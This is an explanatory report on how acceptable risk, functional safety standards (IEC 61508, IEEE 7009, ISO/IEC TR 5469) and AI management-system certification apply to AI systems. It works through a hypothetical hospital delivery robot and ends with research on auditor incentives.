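None of the four texts contains the figure of 0.00025 or any other figure for acceptable risk. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. The draft of EN 18228 defines acceptable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", but requires providers to establish the criteria themselves. ISO's medical-device standard likewise requires manufacturers to set objective criteria and does not specify acceptable levels. A company that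 sells robots therefore has to work out what risk society would accept from its robots.

This arrangement makes sense because a single number could hardly suit a delivery robot, a surgical robot and software that screens job applicants, and because the manufacturer knows most about how its product fails. The draft includes an annex on the objective evidence behind acceptability criteria, which should make it easier to challenge a figure chosen for convenience. One note in the draft says consultation is useful when providers define their criteria, and another describes advocacy groups and independent experts who could represent affected people.

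The manufacturer gains from a looser risk limit, while the patients who bear the risk did not choose the robot and may not know that a limit exists. Knowing how a machine fails does not give a company special authority to decide how many broken hips are tolerable. A public regulator would have a better claim to set the outer limit, and the hospital could set a stricter one after asking patients and staff.

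Moving the decision to a standards committee would not settle the matter either, because the public knows little about who sits on it and how it reaches agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation concerned about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In November 2026, the Ombudsman called on the European Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

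British safety regulation divides the decision about acceptable risk between a public authority and the organisation that creates the risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive suggested that an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is generally intolerable for a member of the public, and that one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the organisation must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking further precautions unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a mine.

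Suppose the robot meets its limit of 0.00025 serious injuries a year and has a working life of ten years. A better bumper would halve the remaining risk, preventing 0.00125 serious injuries over the robot's life. At €50 a robot, the bumper costs €40,000 for each serious injury prevented, so under ALARP the manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving it out, even though the robot already meets the limit. A laser scanner that achieved the same reduction for €5,000 would cost €4 million per injury prevented, which might well be grossly disproportionate.

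The AI Act words this differently. Article 9(5) calls for reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, that would require the €5,000 scanner and every other design change that is technically feasible and reduces risk. But Article 9(4) calls for an appropriate balance in implementing the measures, which seems to leave some room for cost. Courts cannot settle the point until the high-risk rules apply.

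### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a calculation like the robot's. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other, usually coloured from green to red. Staff place each hazard in a cell and deal first with those in red cells. A matrix is quick to use, needs little data and fits on a slide.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that risk matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

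The robot example shows how this happens (the figures are again illustrative). A hospital defines "occasional" as 0.01 to 1 event a year, "minor" as an injury that causes the loss of up to 10 days of health, and "serious" as one that causes the loss of 10 to 1,000 days. The robot bruises someone's shin 0.9 times a year, with a loss of 9 days each time, or 8.1 days a year. It snags a patient's drip line 0.02 times a year, with a loss of 12 days each time, or 0.24 days a year. Both hazards are occasional, but the matrix ranks the drip-line injury first because it is serious and the bruise is minor. Yet the bruises account for more than 30 times as much expected harm. An injury that caused a loss of 900 days and happened 0.9 times a year would fall in the same cell as the drip-line injury, despite causing over 3,000 times as much expected harm.

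Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Machines that work near people often fit this pattern, because they bump into people far more often than they badly injure them. Cox also pointed out that two people can reasonably put the same hazard in different cells of a matrix if they feel differently about uncertain outcomes.

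Cox recommended using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them, rather than banning them. Narrower bands reduce the errors but don't remove them. A matrix can still help a hospital sort 60 hazards in an afternoon, provided that someone then properly examines the hazards that look serious. Where the hospital has figures for frequency and harm, it should multiply them, because turning them into colours loses information.

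### Harms to rights

Multiplying probability by severity requires a common scale for severity, and harms to fundamental rights may not fit on one. The draft of EN 18228 counts interference with a fundamental right, such as gaining access to someone's personal information without consent, as harm even if nobody suffers any loss. If the robot's cameras film patients in hospital gowns on every trip, the probability of this harm is close to 1. Deciding how many filmed patients equal one broken hip is much harder, and a manufacturer that picked a number would be presenting a moral judgement as a calculation.

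The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit in some circumstances. Freedom from torture is absolute, so no annual rate of torture could be tolerable. Privacy is qualified, so whether the robot may film patients depends on legal conditions, such as whether the filming is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Filming them only rarely does not by itself satisfy those conditions.

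The usual way to handle harms that are hard to compare numerically is to use qualitative criteria. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft of EN 18286 states that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. It lists factors to consider instead, including the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be put right, and whether it falls on children or others at disproportionate risk. From these, a manufacturer could derive a rule that its robot must not store any image from which someone could identify a patient. An inspector can check compliance with that rule without having to weigh a loss of privacy against a physical injury.

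With qualitative criteria, two honest assessors may disagree about how serious a harm is, and neither can prove the other wrong. A standard set of questions at least makes their answers comparable. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* concerns such a questionnaire, for certain deployers that must assess effects on rights under Article 27 of the Act.

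### Risks without a usable frequency

The estimate of 0.5 failures a year assumes that next year will resemble last year, and a software update can break that assumption overnight. The frequency of attacks that take control of the robots is even harder to estimate, because an attacker chooses when to act and may try again with a better method. A hospital could write "0.001 a year" beside this hazard, but the figure would be a guess. Catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models are harder still to estimate, because nobody can wait for a record of accidents.

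One response is to limit the harm without estimating its frequency. A hospital that cannot say how often an update will go wrong can still set precautionary limits, such as keeping the updated robot in service corridors for a month or capping its speed at 0.5 metres per second wherever there are patients. The AI Act does something similar when it bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Dhiman notes that the classification depends mainly on whether a use is on a list, not on a measured probability of harm. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* cites biometric identification in public spaces and AI in critical infrastructure as cases where severity triggers stricter controls.

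Critics argue that the Act's lists can misjudge risks. Precaution also has drawbacks. A slower robot makes fewer deliveries, so nurses may have to carry medicines themselves and spend less time with patients. A hospital should compare the robot with the nurses' current arrangements, which also lead to accidents, and relax the speed limit when it has better evidence. Until then, a speed limit has an advantage over a doubtful estimate because it reduces the harm from faults that nobody predicted, as long as the part of the robot that enforces it keeps working when other parts fail.

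## How fail-safe standards limit the harm of a failure

Engineers have to decide what a robot should do when part of it fails, and then show that it will almost always do so. IEC 61508, which covers functional safety in all kinds of electrical and electronic equipment, offers a method for this. IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design specifically for autonomous systems.

### When stopping is not safe

For a delivery robot, failing safely usually means standing still. The manufacturer can fit brakes that springs close unless electric power holds them open, so a flat battery or a cut cable stops the robot without relying on software.

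A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, normally because spare equipment takes over. This costs more, but it is necessary where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft. Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced service. For example, if one of the robot's two cameras failed, the robot could finish its trip at half speed and then refuse new deliveries. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar quality, robustness, among those that autonomous systems need. Its definition covers incorrect input, such as readings from a faulty sensor, as well as broken parts.

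One of their case studies is a drone that inspects underground mines, where it cannot use GPS and may lose its signal. It would fall if it switched off its motors, and it cannot hover indefinitely. Its designers wanted it to retrace its path and land safely. That requires working motors, sensors and navigation, so much more of the system has to survive the original fault than with a spring-loaded brake. The hazards included flying too close to surfaces, hitting mine equipment and, in the worst case, causing a fire or explosion.

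Stopping can be dangerous in a hospital corridor too, because the robot might block a fire door or halt halfway into a lift. If staff can release the brakes by hand, they can push it aside, but an 80 kg robot with its brakes off could roll down a ramp. A software agent may also do harm by halting, for instance partway through a batch of payments. Designers therefore have to define a safe state for each situation and check that the system can reach it from there. Farrell and colleagues describe a French army challenge for teams of people and robots in which it is still an open question how to guarantee fairly basic behaviour, such as turning back when communication is lost.

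### How IEC 61508 works

A basic guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor to show what functional safety covers. It includes a sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats, because the sensor has to respond correctly when the temperature rises. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not included, because it does not have to respond to anything. By the same reasoning, the robot's backup stop falls under functional safety and a soft bumper does not. Like Article 9 of the AI Act, the guide puts inherently safe design first.

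The method starts with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could cause harm and what the equipment has to do about it. The guide's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The analysis might show that the blade has to stop within one second whenever someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, and this is called the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, given how badly the blade could injure someone and how often people lift the cover.

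The robot's safety function might be to stop within 0.7 metres if it is moving and a person is within 1 metre of its front (the distances are illustrative). The backup does this by cutting power to the motors and applying the brakes. The requirement applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the brakes, and to any critical action by a person. A dependable scanner is not enough, because the relay or the brake may fail.

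IEC 61508 distinguishes between random and systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from processes such as wear, which can weld a relay's contacts together. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from experience with thousands of them. Systematic failures have a definite cause in the design, manufacture or use of the equipment, such as a software bug or a hazard missing from the specification. Replacing a part with an identical one does not help, because the failure will recur under the same conditions. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures mainly by requiring people to specify, design and check the system with suitable rigour.

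IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how dependable a safety function must be. For functions that are rarely needed (low-demand mode), each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, gives the limit for this mode as one demand a year. For functions needed more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table shows the low-demand ranges, which also appear in Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions*.

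| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To claim SIL 2, a manufacturer must both show by calculation that its hardware falls in the right range and apply the techniques that the standard specifies for that level against systematic failures.

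### Calculating the robot's backup stop

The manufacturer has already worked out that the backup may fail on no more than 1 demand in 200, a probability of 0.005. To check whether it meets this limit, engineers need to know the rate, λ, at which it fails without anyone noticing. Suppose λ is 0.000001 an hour, or about one failure in 114 years of operation. A technician tests the backup once a year, so the interval between tests, T, is 8,760 hours.

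Just after a test, the backup almost certainly works. The probability that it has a hidden fault then rises steadily to about λT, or 0.0088, just before the next test. The average over the year is half of this:

λT/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

This is about 1 failure in 228 demands, which is within SIL 2 and just better than the limit. The formula is simplified, and IEC (2010) gives an example technique for this kind of calculation in Part 6 of the standard.

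The result depends heavily on the yearly test. If the hospital skips one, the average over the two years doubles to 0.0088 and the backup no longer meets the limit. The formula also holds only if the test finds every fault. Pressing the stop button and seeing the robot halt, for example, tests the brake but not the sensor that is supposed to detect a patient. If the yearly tests missed 10% of faults throughout the robot's ten-year life, the average over those years would be about 0.0083.

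The risk to patients also depends on how often the robot needs its backup. An explanation from the IEC, reproduced in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, gives the rate of hazardous events as the demand rate multiplied by the average probability of failure on demand. This holds only if the protection is adequately independent of the controls it backs up. With the earlier estimates of 0.5 demands a year and a 10% chance of serious injury if the backup fails, the risk is:

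0.5 × 0.0044 × 0.10 = 0.00022 serious injuries per robot per year

The limit is 0.00025. If a navigation update makes the robot pass closer to people, and its main controls fail to stop for someone once a year instead of once every two years, the risk doubles to 0.00044. That is well over the limit, even though the backup has not changed and is still within the SIL 2 range. To bring the risk back within the limit, the backup would have to fail on no more than 1 demand in 400.

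The manufacturer could withdraw the update or have technicians test the backup every six months, which would bring the risk back to 0.00022, but it has to notice the problem first. Engineers who review only changes to safety equipment would miss it, so a review of any update should include its effect on the demand rate. Monitoring would also help, because across 100 robots the main controls would fail about 100 times a year instead of 50, a difference that should be visible within a few months.

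### Failures with a shared cause

Another remedy is to add a second backup with its own sensor, wiring and brake. Either of the two channels could stop the robot, so a patient would be in danger only if both had failed. If their failures were completely independent, the average probability of this would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.000026, which is roughly 170 times lower than for one channel. (The divisor is 3 because the probability of a fault in both channels rises with the square of the time since the last test, and the average of a square over the interval is a third of its final value.)

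In practice, one event can disable both channels. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A power surge might damage both circuits, or a technician might misalign both sensors on the same afternoon. Suppose that 10% of dangerous failures affect both channels. The average probability that both fail is then:

((0.9λT)²)/3 + 0.1λT/2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

The second channel still cuts the backup's probability of failure almost tenfold, but about 95% of the remaining probability comes from shared causes. A third identical channel would therefore reduce it very little. The manufacturer would do better to use different kinds of sensor, give each channel its own power supply and have different people maintain each channel.

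If both channels used the same faulty machine-learning model to recognise people, they would tend to miss the same patients. With 80% of failures shared, the average probability of failure would be 0.0035, only a fifth lower than with a single channel.

### What IEEE 7009 adds

IEC 61508 assumes that engineers can specify what the protective equipment must do. This is harder for a machine that chooses its own actions in places its designers have never seen. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022; first presented in 2021) described the early development of a standard for this problem. It attributed failures to environmental stress, worn components and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. An inadequate model can cause a failure even when nothing breaks, as when a robot stops too late because its software treats a patient on crutches as furniture.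 The paper included one example from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector.

According to IEEE (2024), the project began in June 2017 and the standard came out in July 2024. It provides a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, and is meant for users and regulators as well as developers. Wallace, who chairs the working group that wrote it, calls it a requirement-based framework in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. The index terms in IEEE's catalogue include anomalous behaviour, design constraints, residual risk, regulatory context and responsible stakeholder, so the standard covers more than the reliability of parts such as brakes. A design along these lines for the hospital robot would define which behaviour counts as anomalous, what the robot does when it occurs,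 who is responsible and what risk remains.

An earlier description of the project, in IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, said the standard would give developers a method for grading how safely a system fails, "on a scale from weak to strong", and for certifying the result. The scope of the published standard does not mention a scale or certification. A hospital should therefore not expect IEEE 7009 to provide a grade for comparing two robots, as it could compare two safety functions by their SILs.

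The working group also published the list of literature it used as an evidence base. Wallace counts 505 sources in the version released with the standard, including 365 systematic syntheses of research, 70 individual empirical studies, 44 standards and a small number of summaries and operational sources. This total overstates the evidence behind the standard because it includes material for a planned extension. The June 2023 version, the last before the ballot opened that November, had 322 entries. Wallace also warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard. The list makes it easier to check what the group could have consulted, but it contains no evidence on whether robots designed to IEEE 7009 hurt fewer people.

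The extension, P7009.1, became an official project in November 2024. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes it as a standard for intervening, as part of an organisation's safety management system, when a system in operation behaves anomalously. It would connect the robot's engineering to the hospital's procedures, including the nurse's report that the robot has begun to pass too close.

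### Why learned components strain these methods

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a Technical Report on AI and functional safety, came out in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Much of the report concerns machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

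Engineers normally check a safety function against its specification, line by line. With a learned component, the training data largely replace the specification, and they contain no explicit requirement that, for example, a robot must recognise a person lying on the floor. If the data include no such people, the model may never learn to recognise them. Engineers can add examples, but TR 5469 points out that data added to reduce one risk can affect the model's performance on others. This makes it difficult to verify each protective measure separately, which is how engineers would verify conventional software.

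The formulas for the backup stop don't capture this kind of fault. Suppose the backup uses a model that cannot recognise people on the floor, and 1 demand in 100 involves someone who has fallen. The backup will then fail on at least 1 demand in 100, twice the permitted share, however often technicians test its relays. If a second channel uses the same model, it will fail on the same demands.

Training a different model for the second channel may not solve the problem. Two models that learned from the same data can have the same gaps, and TR 5469 notes that inputs designed to cause errors in one model often cause errors in models with a different structure. It suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. These measures should reduce the overlap in failures, but engineers can't assume that it is 10%. They would have to estimate it by testing both models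 on the same difficult cases. A model's confidence score doesn't reliably reveal its errors either, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

Conditions also change after training. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for example because the hospital installs brighter lights or the manufacturer replaces a camera with a newer type. In concept drift, the right response to an input changes. A model may have learned how much distance the robot needs when it travels at 1 metre per second. If the manufacturer raises the top speed, that distance is no longer safe, even though the corridor looks the same. Retraining can correct both problems, but the manufacturer then needs to show that the new model is safe.

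### How much testing is enough

If a specification cannot establish whether a component is safe, engineers can test the component many times and count the failures. If there are none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure probability, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the probability is below 1 in 1,000, because a component with that failure probability would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all.

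To show that the robot's backup fails on fewer than 1 demand in 200, the manufacturer would need about 600 demands without a failure. With 100 robots in hospitals, that would take 12 years, because their main controls together fail only 50 times a year. Showing that the backup fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 would take about 3,000 demands without a failure, or 60 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 demands. The manufacturer therefore has to stage most of the demands itself.

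Staging 3,000 demands is feasible, but making them independent and realistic is much harder. Sending the robot towards the same dummy in the same corridor 3,000 times mostly repeats one test. The demands should vary as real ones do, with people of different heights in different light, some of them in wheelchairs or on the floor. TR 5469 likewise states that statistical tests of AI are valid only if the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use. It also suggests testing rare but severe events more often than they occur in reality. This is sensible, but engineers must then weight the results before using them to estimate how often the backup would fail in a hospital.

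A week of intensive testing would mostly show how well the sensor and software respond when the brakes and relays are known to work. It would reveal little about hardware faults that build up over a year, so the manufacturer needs the λT/2 calculation as well as the tests. It also needs to repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model.

Simulation can supply far more cases, including some too dangerous to stage. Its results are useful only if the simulated cameras, floors and brakes behave like real ones. Farrell and colleagues' workshop report describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, which engineers analysed against 20 requirements. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. For the hospital robot, a reasonable compromise would be to search for difficult cases in simulation and then stage a sample of them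 in a real corridor.

### Simple safeguards around complex software

The most promising way to avoid much of this testing is to keep the learned software out of the safety function. A laser scanner and a relay could stop the robot whenever anything came within a set distance, regardless of the navigation model's output. Engineers know how such parts fail and can test them thoroughly. The navigation model could then make mistakes without necessarily hurting anyone, although each mistake might still require the scanner and relay to stop the robot.

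TR 5469 describes several arrangements of this kind. A monitor can switch to a simple backup when it detects unsafe behaviour, or a supervisor, called a "safety cage", can let the AI choose freely within fixed limits on quantities such as speed. The limits have to allow for momentum, since a robot that starts braking at the edge of the safe zone will end up outside it. Limits that are too tight will determine nearly all of the robot's behaviour, leaving little point in using AI.

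The safeguard also has to be independent in practice. Farrell and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection project in which a safety system runs in parallel with the robot's control system and must be physically separate from it. A person can also act as the safeguard, but people are fallible. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes control from an automated car because she does not notice black ice and cannot understand why the car is going so slowly.

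Simple safeguards have two main drawbacks. They often cannot tell a patient from a curtain, so they stop the robot unnecessarily. If this happens several times a day, the robot will obstruct corridors and staff may be tempted to switch the safeguard off. Simple safeguards also work best when the danger depends on something a basic sensor can measure, such as distance, speed or force. A laser scanner cannot detect that the robot has brought the wrong medicine. The hospital could add a barcode check at the ward, which is also simple and independent, but many decisions made by AI have no equally simple safety test.

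In some cases a learned component might improve the safety function. A camera with a good model could recognise a fallen patient whose body lies below the scanner's beam. The manufacturer could use the camera alongside the scanner, so that either one can stop the robot. The camera could then detect people the scanner misses, and the robot would not depend on the model for anything the scanner already detects, though it would stop unnecessarily more often.

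### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for deciding how to treat AI in or near a safety function. The scheme considers both how the AI is used and how far engineers can show that it has the properties needed for safety.

| Use of AI | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| A: in the safety-related system while it operates | A learned model decides when the backup stops the robot |
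| B: only in developing that system | An AI tool helps to write the backup's software |
| C: outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The navigation model affects how often the robot needs its backup |
| D: outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer predicts when to order new batteries |

The second question divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards, but they need additional methods for Class II. No known set of methods reduces the risk of Class III sufficiently, so the scheme allows it only in use D. The scheme also allows AI to keep learning during operation only in use D. A robot whose navigation model kept learning on the wards would therefore not fit the scheme, because changes in its navigation could place more demands on the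 backup.

TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements that a manufacturer could conform to. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to provide them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will contain requirements for using AI within safety functions, protecting AI systems with conventional safety functions, and developing safety functions with AI, and people should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI reports that experts from SC 42, the international AI committee, are writing the series jointly with the IEC's functional safety committee. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to the status page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

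The IEC is also revising IEC 61508 itself. It lists a clarification on AI among the main changes to the scope of the third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition. The final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, was ready for formal approval in May 2026, according to the entry for the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Until ISO and the IEC publish TS 22440, a manufacturer that wants to use a learned model to determine when its robot stops will have to choose its own additional methods and justify them in its safety case.

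## How certification works and what a certificate proves

A hospital that writes its own rules for a robot has an interest in finding them adequate, and so does a manufacturer that writes its own safety case. Patients, customers and insurers may therefore want someone else to check. For management systems, the checker is usually a certification body, a company that audits an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. A certificate is better evidence that a hospital follows its procedures than that any particular robot is safe.

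### From application to certificate

Suppose the hospital wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. It first proposes a scope, which may include or exclude its delivery robots. It then chooses a certification body much as it would any other supplier, by comparing prices, reputation and experience.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) sets the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by the American accreditation body IAS, covers the procedure step by step. The hospital's application describes its sites, processes, any outsourced work and any consultants who helped build the management system. The certification body decides whether it is competent to do the audit and how long the audit should take, given the hospital's size, complexity and risks. It gives the hospital the auditors' names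 so that the hospital can object to any of them, and the two agree the dates in advance.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the hospital's documents and judge whether it is ready for the full audit. They would read its AI policy, its risk assessment and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen. They would also check that the hospital carries out internal audits and management reviews. In stage 2, the auditors visit the hospital to check whether staff do what the documents require. An auditor might ask a night nurse how she would stop the robot, watch a porter restart it, and trace one near-miss report from the incident log to the management review.

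Auditors check only a sample of what an organization does, so they can miss problems. The robot makes about 22,000 trips a year, and an auditor who watched it for a whole day would see about 60 of them. Auditors can review records faster than they can watch trips, but they still take samples. Suppose the hospital has 400 incident records and staff closed 20 of them without investigating. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has about a 35% chance of seeing none of those 20. If she picks 60, the chance falls to about 4%. If only one record were mishandled, such as a report of a serious near-miss, a random sample of 20 would miss it 95% of the time. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that no audit guarantees complete conformity.

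Suppose the auditor finds that two of the last five software updates lack the robot manager's approval, which the hospital's procedure requires. She records a nonconformity against a specific requirement and describes the evidence. She must not suggest the cause or a solution, because she would then be auditing her own advice the following year.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, for example because there is significant doubt that the organisation controls a process effectively. Otherwise it is minor, although several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can amount to a major one. Two missing approvals out of five would probably be major, because the hospital could not be sure which software was running among its patients. A missing date on one approval form would be minor.

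The hospital must analyse the cause of each nonconformity and propose a correction. For a minor one, a plan is enough at this point. For a major one, the certification body must verify the correction before it can certify the hospital. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. This protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client, but the people who decide work for the same company as the auditor and depend on the same fees.

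### Keeping, narrowing and losing a certificate

Certification normally runs in three-year cycles. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in years when it renews the certificate. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the initial certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole system, but always include complaints, changes, internal audits and the previous year's nonconformities. Before the three years end, a recertification audit assesses whether the system as a whole still works.

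If the manufacturer updates the robot's software every month, eleven updates could reach the wards between one annual audit and the next. The certification body relies on the hospital's change control to manage these updates, and checks a sample afterwards. It can also audit at short notice or unannounced, for instance to investigate a complaint, if it has told its clients in advance the conditions under which it may do so.

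If the hospital no longer meets the requirements or refuses an audit, the certification body must suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the hospital does not fix the problem by then, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to exclude the parts that fail. The hospital could therefore lose certification for its robots and still truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its appointment software.

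### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every kind of management system, so an experienced auditor of quality systems might know nothing about machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level and at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, with at least one year related to AI. The audit team must also know the client's sector and the technology within the scope. For the hospital, the team would need to know something about healthcare and the robot's computer vision.

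ISO/IEC 42006 requires the leader of an audit team to have taken part in at least three earlier audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done so when the standard came out in July 2025. It therefore accepts three information-security audits instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. As a result, some of the first AI certificates may come from teams whose leaders had taken part in very few AI audits.

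Several other rules concern independence and access:

- A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment".
- A mandatory annex covers audit time, which should make it harder to win clients by offering a quick, cheap audit.
- Before the audit, the client must declare any relevant material that it will not show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If they cannot audit the system adequately without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.

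Accreditation bodies such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States assess whether certification bodies follow these rules, partly by watching them carry out audits. CEPA reports that in January 2026 UKAS accredited BSI, its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB publishes the names of certification bodies that apply for accreditation and invites comments on them.

Accreditation bodies also charge the certification bodies they assess, so they have the same conflict of interest. It is probably weaker in the EU, where each country has a single national accreditation body and a certification body cannot easily look for a more lenient one. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete, including ANAB and IAS.

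Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through international agreements, so a certificate from a body accredited in London can be accepted in Toronto without another audit. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC, used to manage these agreements. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. UKAS says that the new body's recognition arrangement replaces the two older ones and that existing accreditations remain valid during the transition.

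### How to read a certificate

A certificate covers less than a whole company or machine, although people often take "certified" to describe all of it. The table shows what each kind of certificate covers and the standard that applies to the certifier.

| What the certifier assesses | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A management system (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | The hospital's procedures for using robots | Does the hospital run its system as ISO/IEC 42001 requires? |
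| A product (ISO/IEC 17065) | One model of delivery robot | Does this model meet stated requirements, such as a stopping distance? |
| A person (ISO/IEC 17024) | The technician who tests the backup stop | Has she shown the required competence? |

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. An "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" sticker on a robot would therefore be misleading, because the auditors examined the manufacturer's management system rather than the robot. A product certifier may use the management-system certificate as part of its evidence but must still assess the product.

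A hospital choosing a robot should first check the name on the manufacturer's certificate, which might belong to a parent company or a different subsidiary. It should then read the scope, which states what the certificate covers. For example, the certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced in November 2024 covered four named AI services. If a robot manufacturer's scope mentions only its customer-service chatbot, the certificate does not cover the robot's navigation.

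The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. The hospital can ask for that statement, but the manufacturer may refuse to share it.

Finally, the hospital should check who issued the certificate, when it expires and whether the issuer is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, because accreditation to certify quality systems is not enough. The accreditation body's website should show which standards the issuer is accredited for. Anyone can also check an accredited management-system certificate in the IAF's CertSearch database, which can alert users when a certificate they follow expires or loses its validity.

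However, CertSearch is incomplete. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certification bodies to use it, and its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that voluntarily uploading certificate data may be inadmissible under accreditation law. A missing entry therefore does not by itself show that a certificate is false, but it is a reason to contact the issuer.

The totals in ISO's survey of certificates are easy to overinterpret. Mesopartner points out that important certification bodies take part in some years and not in others, which makes comparisons over time unreliable. Some certification bodies also used to report the number of certificates when ISO had asked for the number of certified sites, so ISO began asking for separate figures in 2018.

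### When the client chooses and pays the auditor

All these checks depend on an auditor who is willing to report bad news to the organisation that pays her employer. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises clients' payments as a potential threat to impartiality. A certification body known for strictness may lose clients to more lenient competitors. But a certificate from a body that approves everyone is worth little, so certification bodies also have a reason to protect their reputations. Which incentive is stronger is an empirical question.

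The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's environmental regulator. Under the existing system, industrial plants had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The system already had safeguards that would look respectable in a certification scheme. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

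These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which at most plants was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Some auditors had evidently not measured anything.

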